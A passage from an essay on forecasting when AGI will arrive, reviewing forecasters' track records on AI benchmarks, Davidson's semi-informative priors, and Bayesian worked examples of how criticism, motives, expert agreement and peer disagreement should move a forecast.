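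Errors made years apart are better evidence of bias, because forecasters had time to learn from the first. Hypermind's forecasts were too low in 2022, as were the tournament superforecasters' AI forecasts in 2025 and the LEAP experts' forecasts in 2026. But Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were about right, as were those of the AI Digest's respondents on most benchmarks for 2025. This suggests that people who follow AI closely can correct the bias, at least over a single year.

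LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast nearly the same task length for the end of 2026, and all three forecasts were too low. The groups probably relied on the same published trend, so their agreement should have added little confidence in the forecasts.

### From test scores to AGI dates

Epoch AI used the AI Digest survey to check whether people who expect AGI soon are better at forecasting AI in general, which would be a reason to trust their dates. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was unrelated to how likely people thought a global catastrophe was.

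The groups may have tied because many people with late dates also expect rapid progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* expected it around 2031. According to Epoch AI, one important disagreement between them is over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. If so, a high score on FrontierMath does little to show which of them is right. It is stronger evidence against someone who gave a late date because they expected AI to remain bad at mathematics for a long time.

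The mathematics results also show that AI can gain abilities in an unexpected order. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, and those in the 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The surveys had different respondents, so the dates are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that researchers expected such a problem to be among the last things AI would manage. But AI solved one while it still lacked some ordinary human abilities. Computers beat the world chess champion only in 1997, later than Simon expected, and general intelligence did not follow.

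LEAP's participants have continued to forecast late dates for AGI. In spring 2026, before the Navier–Stokes solution, the institute asked about a system that could beat a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is a much harder target than Legg's minimal AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

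The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from different people do not combine exactly. Both groups expected progress to be slower than it was on every AI measure in Todd's comparison that has already passed their forecast. But they were asked when AI would outperform professionals across whole occupations, and none of their resolved forecasts covered anything close to that.

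*AI 2027* allows a more direct estimate of dates from scored predictions. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect them later, because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow. Although they had just graded the same predictions together, their median dates for full automation of coding differed in February 2026. Kokotajlo's was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

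## How much each kind of evidence should move a forecast of AGI

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the same predictions together and still gave dates years apart for the full automation of coding. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. One reason is that people seldom say how far a particular piece of evidence should move their forecasts. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this, and putting numbers into it makes it easier to see which assumptions cause the disagreement.

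### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To take account of new evidence, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a fifth of a shop's parcels arrive late, and the shop sends a warning email for 60% of the late ones and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio of an email is 60/10, or 6, so getting one raises the odds that a parcel will be late from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a 60% chance.

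The claim to test is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and I use that definition here. It is much harder to achieve than Legg's minimal AGI. All the likelihoods below are illustrative, because nobody has counted, for example, how often critics attack forecasts that later come true.

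### Where to start

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson wanted a starting probability, or prior, that did not depend on anyone's opinion of current AI systems. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much time, labour and computing power researchers have used, and that they have not yet built AGI.

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. After 64 failed years, at the end of 2020, the rule gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of developing AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten.

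He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year probability, 1/*N*. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

To choose *N*, he considered several reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
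| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |

Davidson thought all these arguments were fairly weak. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. He settled on 1 in 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researchers' work instead of years raised this to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

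The method can be updated to the end of 2026, after 70 years without success. The table compares it with two other reference classes.

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Years of AI research, starting from 1 in 300 | 1% |
| Years of AI research, using Laplace's rule | 5% |
| AI researchers, if their number grows 11% a year | 34% |
| Dated technology forecasts up to ten years ahead | About 40% |

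The 34% comes from an argument by a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the online post in which Davidson introduced his work. If the number of people in a field grows exponentially until the field ends, most of them work in it near the end, and a randomly chosen one has an even chance of being within one doubling time of it. Davidson's central figure for growth in the number of AI researchers is 11% a year, or a doubling every 6.6 years, which gives a 34% chance that the end comes within four years. The argument assumes that the field ends with AGI. It would also have given 34% for every earlier four-year period with the same growth. If those estimates had been right, the chance of ten such periods in a row passing without AGI would have been only about 1.5%.

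The 40% is the share of forecasts that Fye's group counted as correct, rounded up, and is probably too high for extreme forecasts. Still, the choice of reference class alone can move the starting estimate from 5% to 40%, before the forecaster looks at any AI system. Giving those two classes equal weight would produce a starting estimate of 22.5%, close to the 20% used in the worked example.

### Objections to the prior

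The main objection to Davidson's method is that it assumes a fixed chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the method, argued that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, but several people had made one by the late nineteenth century. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison found a good filament by testing thousands of plant materials, each with a small chance of working. Both are right about part of the history, since Edison began his tests only after decades of work on electricity.

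Davidson anticipated the objection and also modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. This made early success much less likely, but after about 50 years the two models agreed to within a factor of two, because the number of remaining steps was unknown. If we knew that AGI still needed three independent breakthroughs that researchers have failed to make since 1956, even Laplace's rule would give only 0.8% by 2036 instead of 20%. The dispute about fixed chances is therefore mostly about whether anyone can list the remaining steps.

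Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make every assumption clear in the introduction, with papers whose readers must search for the assumptions. The most important assumption in Davidson's report is the first-year probability, which he acknowledges rests on subjective judgement. He also says that his method might not respond to a small change in the definition of AGI.

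The method also weakens the popular sceptical argument that decades of failure make AGI unlikely to arrive soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then 70 years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. Failure lowers a forecast sharply only if the forecaster expected quick success. Anyone who gives early AGI a very low probability must therefore have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries.

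Davidson meant his prior as a starting point and suggested adjusting it for expert surveys, estimates of the computing power AGI would need, and the gap between current systems and AGI. In 2021 he thought that gap made AGI unlikely within a few years, and gave scientific research as an example of what AI could not do. That example is much less convincing now. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed published models of AI timelines and found that those built on the details of AI development predicted AGI sooner than those built on reference classes. They rated Davidson's the best of the reference-class models. To move from its 1% probability of AGI by 2030 to 20%, a forecaster needs evidence about 23 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it does not.

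### What criticism is worth

Suppose 90% of bold forecasts that prove right are sharply criticized, and 98% of those that prove wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.92, so sharp criticism would lower the probability that a forecast is right from 20% to about 19%. Criticism is very weak evidence because almost any bold forecast attracts it, as both Callendar's and Ehrlich's did. Its absence would be much stronger evidence. By the same figures, 10% of right forecasts and 2% of wrong ones avoid sharp criticism, so its absence would raise the probability from 20% to 56%. But only about one bold forecast in 28 would avoid it.

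Now suppose that 20% of forecasts that prove right face a specific objection that nobody can answer well, compared with 60% of those that prove wrong. The likelihood ratio is one third, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 12, and the probability falls from 20% to about 8%. The widening gap that Naam found between AI's performance on METR's tests and on real work could be such an objection, unless more data close the gap or someone explains it.

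If critics search hard for an unanswered objection and find none, a forecaster should raise her probability. Suppose such a search finds nothing 80% of the time when the forecast is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a probability of 20% rises to 33%. On these figures, she should expect critics to find an unanswered objection 52% of the time. Averaged over both outcomes, her probability after the search is still 20%. If it weren't, she could have changed her mind before the search began. Someone who lowers her forecast when an objection appears, but never raises it when a thorough search finds none, will drift towards disbelief whatever the truth is.

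Laypeople have difficulty telling whether an objection has an answer. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggested that novices watch the course of a debate to decide whom to trust. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every point and her opponent offers none, she probably knows more, even if the audience cannot judge the rebuttals. But Goldman warned that a fast, polished reply may only show practice at debating.

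### Motives and records

A forecaster's motive affects how much her forecast should move a listener. Suppose that researchers with nothing to gain would predict AGI by 2030 in 60% of cases where it was coming and 20% of cases where it was not. Their prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a listener's probability from 20% to 43%. The executive's prediction in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.5 and raised the probability only to 27%. A listener who learns that a supposedly neutral researcher owns shares in an AI company should therefore lower her estimate from 43% to 27%.

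Goldman gives an example of how much funding can matter. Among published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain all of the gap, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs.

A scored record can move a forecast much further. Suppose a panel with a good record on AI questions gives AGI by 2030 less than a 10% chance, and that it gives chances this low to 15% of the events that happen and 60% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, which lowers a 20% forecast to about 6%.

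The panel's forecast should count for less if it earned its record on elections and wars. Suppose there is an even chance that its skill carries over to AI, and that without this skill it would give low figures to 60% of events whether or not they were going to happen. If AGI is coming, the chance of a low figure is then 37.5%, the average of 15% with the skill and 60% without it. If AGI is not coming, the chance is 60% either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.625, which lowers a 20% probability of AGI only to about 14%.

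Superforecasters' actual record gives some reason to prefer the weaker figure. In the 2022 tournament, they gave less than a 10% chance to three of the four AI achievements that later happened. Four related outcomes are too few to measure how often superforecasters make this mistake, but they suggest that a low probability from the group is not strong evidence that an AI advance won't happen.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may later become easy. Few people can now work out whether a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Short-term questions about AI become easy within a year or two, but the question of when AGI will arrive will not become easy in time to help the novice.

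### Ten critics with one argument

If ten critics each raised a different unanswered objection with a likelihood ratio of one third, a forecaster could multiply the ten ratios together, and a 20% forecast would fall to about one in 236,000. But if nine of the critics were repeating the tenth, the ratio should be counted only once, and the forecast would fall to about 8%.

Goldman showed why. Once a listener knows what critic X thinks, the agreement of critic Y has the likelihood ratio

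P(Y agrees if X is right) / P(Y agrees if X is wrong).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time.

Most critics do some checking of their own. If each of the nine endorses the objection 90% of the time when the forecast is wrong and 88% of the time when it is right, together they lower the probability that the forecast is right from 8% to about 6%. Ten critics are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. The same arithmetic applies to ten executives who all expect AGI soon because they have seen the same graph.

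In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers choose their leaders well. If nine people independently compared the critics' past forecasts and all decided to trust the same critic, their choice would be evidence that she is reliable, even though they added nothing to her argument.

Experts can also reach their views separately and still provide less evidence than their number suggests. Lahno argued in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that a majority of equally competent, independent experts need not be a reliable guide if they all judge the same source of evidence. Suppose a dataset would point against early AGI 20% of the time if early AGI is coming and 60% of the time if it is not, and each expert reads the data correctly 80% of the time. One expert's negative verdict lowers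 a 20% forecast of early AGI to about 13%. If ten experts agree, a listener can be almost sure what the data show, and the forecast falls to 8%. A thousand experts could not lower it noticeably further, because the data themselves may be misleading.

### Disagreement between equals

These calculations treat experts' opinions as evidence for an outside listener. A forecaster who disagrees with someone as well informed as she is, whom philosophers call an epistemic peer, has a harder problem because she also has to weigh her own judgement.

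According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), the most prominent answer to how someone should respond when a peer disagrees is the equal weight view, on which she should give her peer's opinion as much weight as her own. In the usual example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, so neither should stay confident. On this view, a forecaster at 40% who meets a peer at 5% should move to about 22.5%, and so should the peer.

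Under this view, the forecaster may discount her peer because he is tired or has not read the latest results, but not merely because he disagrees with her. A sceptic who would normally consider Hassabis a peer on AI can't stop treating him as one just because he expects AGI soon, and an optimist can't dismiss a sceptic just for giving it a 5% chance.

Critics find this rule too strict. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that two and two make four. She would not change her belief at all, and would conclude that something was wrong with him. On her view, a person can reasonably keep a very well-justified belief when a peer disagrees. David Christensen, who invented the restaurant example, had already published a lottery example that supports the opposite conclusion. Someone who is almost certain that a friend's ticket, one of a million, has lost should give up that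 certainty if the friend checks the numbers and shouts that he has won.

The lottery case shows how an ordinary report can support an extraordinary claim. If people with losing tickets mistakenly announce a win only one time in a million, the likelihood ratio is about a million, enough to raise odds of one in a million to about even. Forecasts of AGI differ because they have often been wrong. An extreme forecast is weak evidence when mistaken forecasts of the same kind are common, even if the forecaster is sincere.

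Thomas Kelly raised another objection in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they meet and split the difference, both will say 80%, and Kelly denies that meeting makes this estimate reasonable. His "total evidence" view counts the original evidence alongside the peers' opinions. Defenders of equal weight reply that the two responded reasonably to each other, even though they based their conclusion on earlier mistakes. On either view, a convergence of forecasts does not show that anyone has read the evidence correctly.

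Splitting the difference also ignores what the two people know. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, worked through three examples of someone deferring to two experts and found that the right response depends on how the experts are related. If two forecasters have both moved from 20% to 40% on the same evidence, a listener who also started at 20% should go to 40%. If their evidence is separate, she should multiply their likelihood ratios, which are both 8/3, as in the example of the minister's resignation, and go to 64%.

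### Counting a trend twice

A forecaster can mistakenly do the same multiplication with a single piece of evidence. Suppose there were an 80% chance of METR's time horizons growing as fast as they have if AGI were coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it were not. The trend would then have a likelihood ratio of 8/3, which would raise a 20% forecast of AGI by 2030 to 40%.

Now suppose she notices the fast growth and so chooses "rapidly improving technologies" as her reference class, which raises her starting point from 20% to 40%. She then adds METR's trend as evidence and reaches 64%. Finally, she learns that a panel of experts agrees with her, and if she gives its opinion a ratio of 8/3 too, she reaches 83%. But the panel relied on the same trend, so she has counted one piece of evidence three times and should still be at 40%.

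Kelly once argued that counting an expert's opinion in addition to the evidence behind it is always double counting. The standard reply is that a competent person's assessment is further evidence, as when a forensic expert confirms what the fingerprints seem to show. The forecaster should therefore update a little on the panel's opinion if its members examined the trend more carefully than she did, but not by another factor of 8/3.

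Sceptics can make the same error by counting past failure twice. The 5% from Laplace's rule already takes into account 70 years without AGI. Halving it to less than 3% because researchers have been failing since the 1950s counts those years again.

Evidence that only partly overlaps is harder to adjust for. Davidson's estimates from computing power are high because computing power has been growing quickly, and that growth is also one cause of METR's trend. Someone who starts from those estimates should give the trend a ratio below 8/3, but nobody knows how far below. Davidson similarly warns users of his method not to count researchers or computing power instead of years if they chose a high first-year probability because they expected research effort to grow quickly.

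### Three forecasters

The table uses illustrative inputs to show how a sceptic, a trend-follower and a record-keeper might combine the evidence. Two of the starting probabilities, 5% and 40%, come from the reference classes, and the third, 20%, lies between them. The other rows are likelihood ratios, and a ratio of 1 means that the forecaster thinks the evidence should not change her forecast.

| Input (illustrative) | Sceptic | Trend-follower | Record-keeper |
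|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Growth in METR's time horizons | 1.5 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| Objection that tests differ from real work | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Company leaders expect AGI soon | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A scored panel gives it under 10% | 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 2% | 73% | 6% |

The sceptic thinks the objection has no answer and that company leaders would make the same forecasts in any case. The trend-follower thinks it can be answered, and that the panel has underestimated AI too often to be informative. The record-keeper relies mainly on the panel.

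The trend-follower's final odds are about 160 times the sceptic's. Their starting points account for a factor of 12.7, the objection for 3, the trend for 1.8, the panel for 1.6 and the company leaders for 1.5. These factors multiply, so on a log scale the starting points account for half of the gap and the objection for about a fifth. The sceptic would end at 17% if she started at 40% and kept all her other views, and so would the trend-follower if he started at 5% and kept his.

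The record-keeper and the trend-follower disagree mainly about the panel, which accounts for a factor of 4 between their odds. If the record-keeper thought there was only an even chance that the panel's skill carried over to AI, she would multiply her odds by 0.625 instead of 0.25, and her forecast would rise from 6% to 14%. Panels' scores on further AI questions could settle much of this disagreement if the questions resembled the tasks that AGI would have to do.

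The trend-follower's 73% also depends on treating his pieces of evidence as independent. If company leaders based their views on the same trend, their forecasts add no new evidence and his forecast should be 64%. If he also chose his reference class because AI was improving quickly, he has counted the trend a third time. Starting at 20% and counting it once would give him 40%.

Starting points can change with events too. Davidson recommends giving weight to several priors, then shifting it towards those that better predicted what happened. Someone who gives equal weight to a class that implies a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and one that implies 40% should lower the second class's weight to 39% if 2030 ends without AGI, or raise it to 89% if AGI arrives by then. Four more years without AGI would therefore leave much of the disagreement between sceptics and optimists unresolved.
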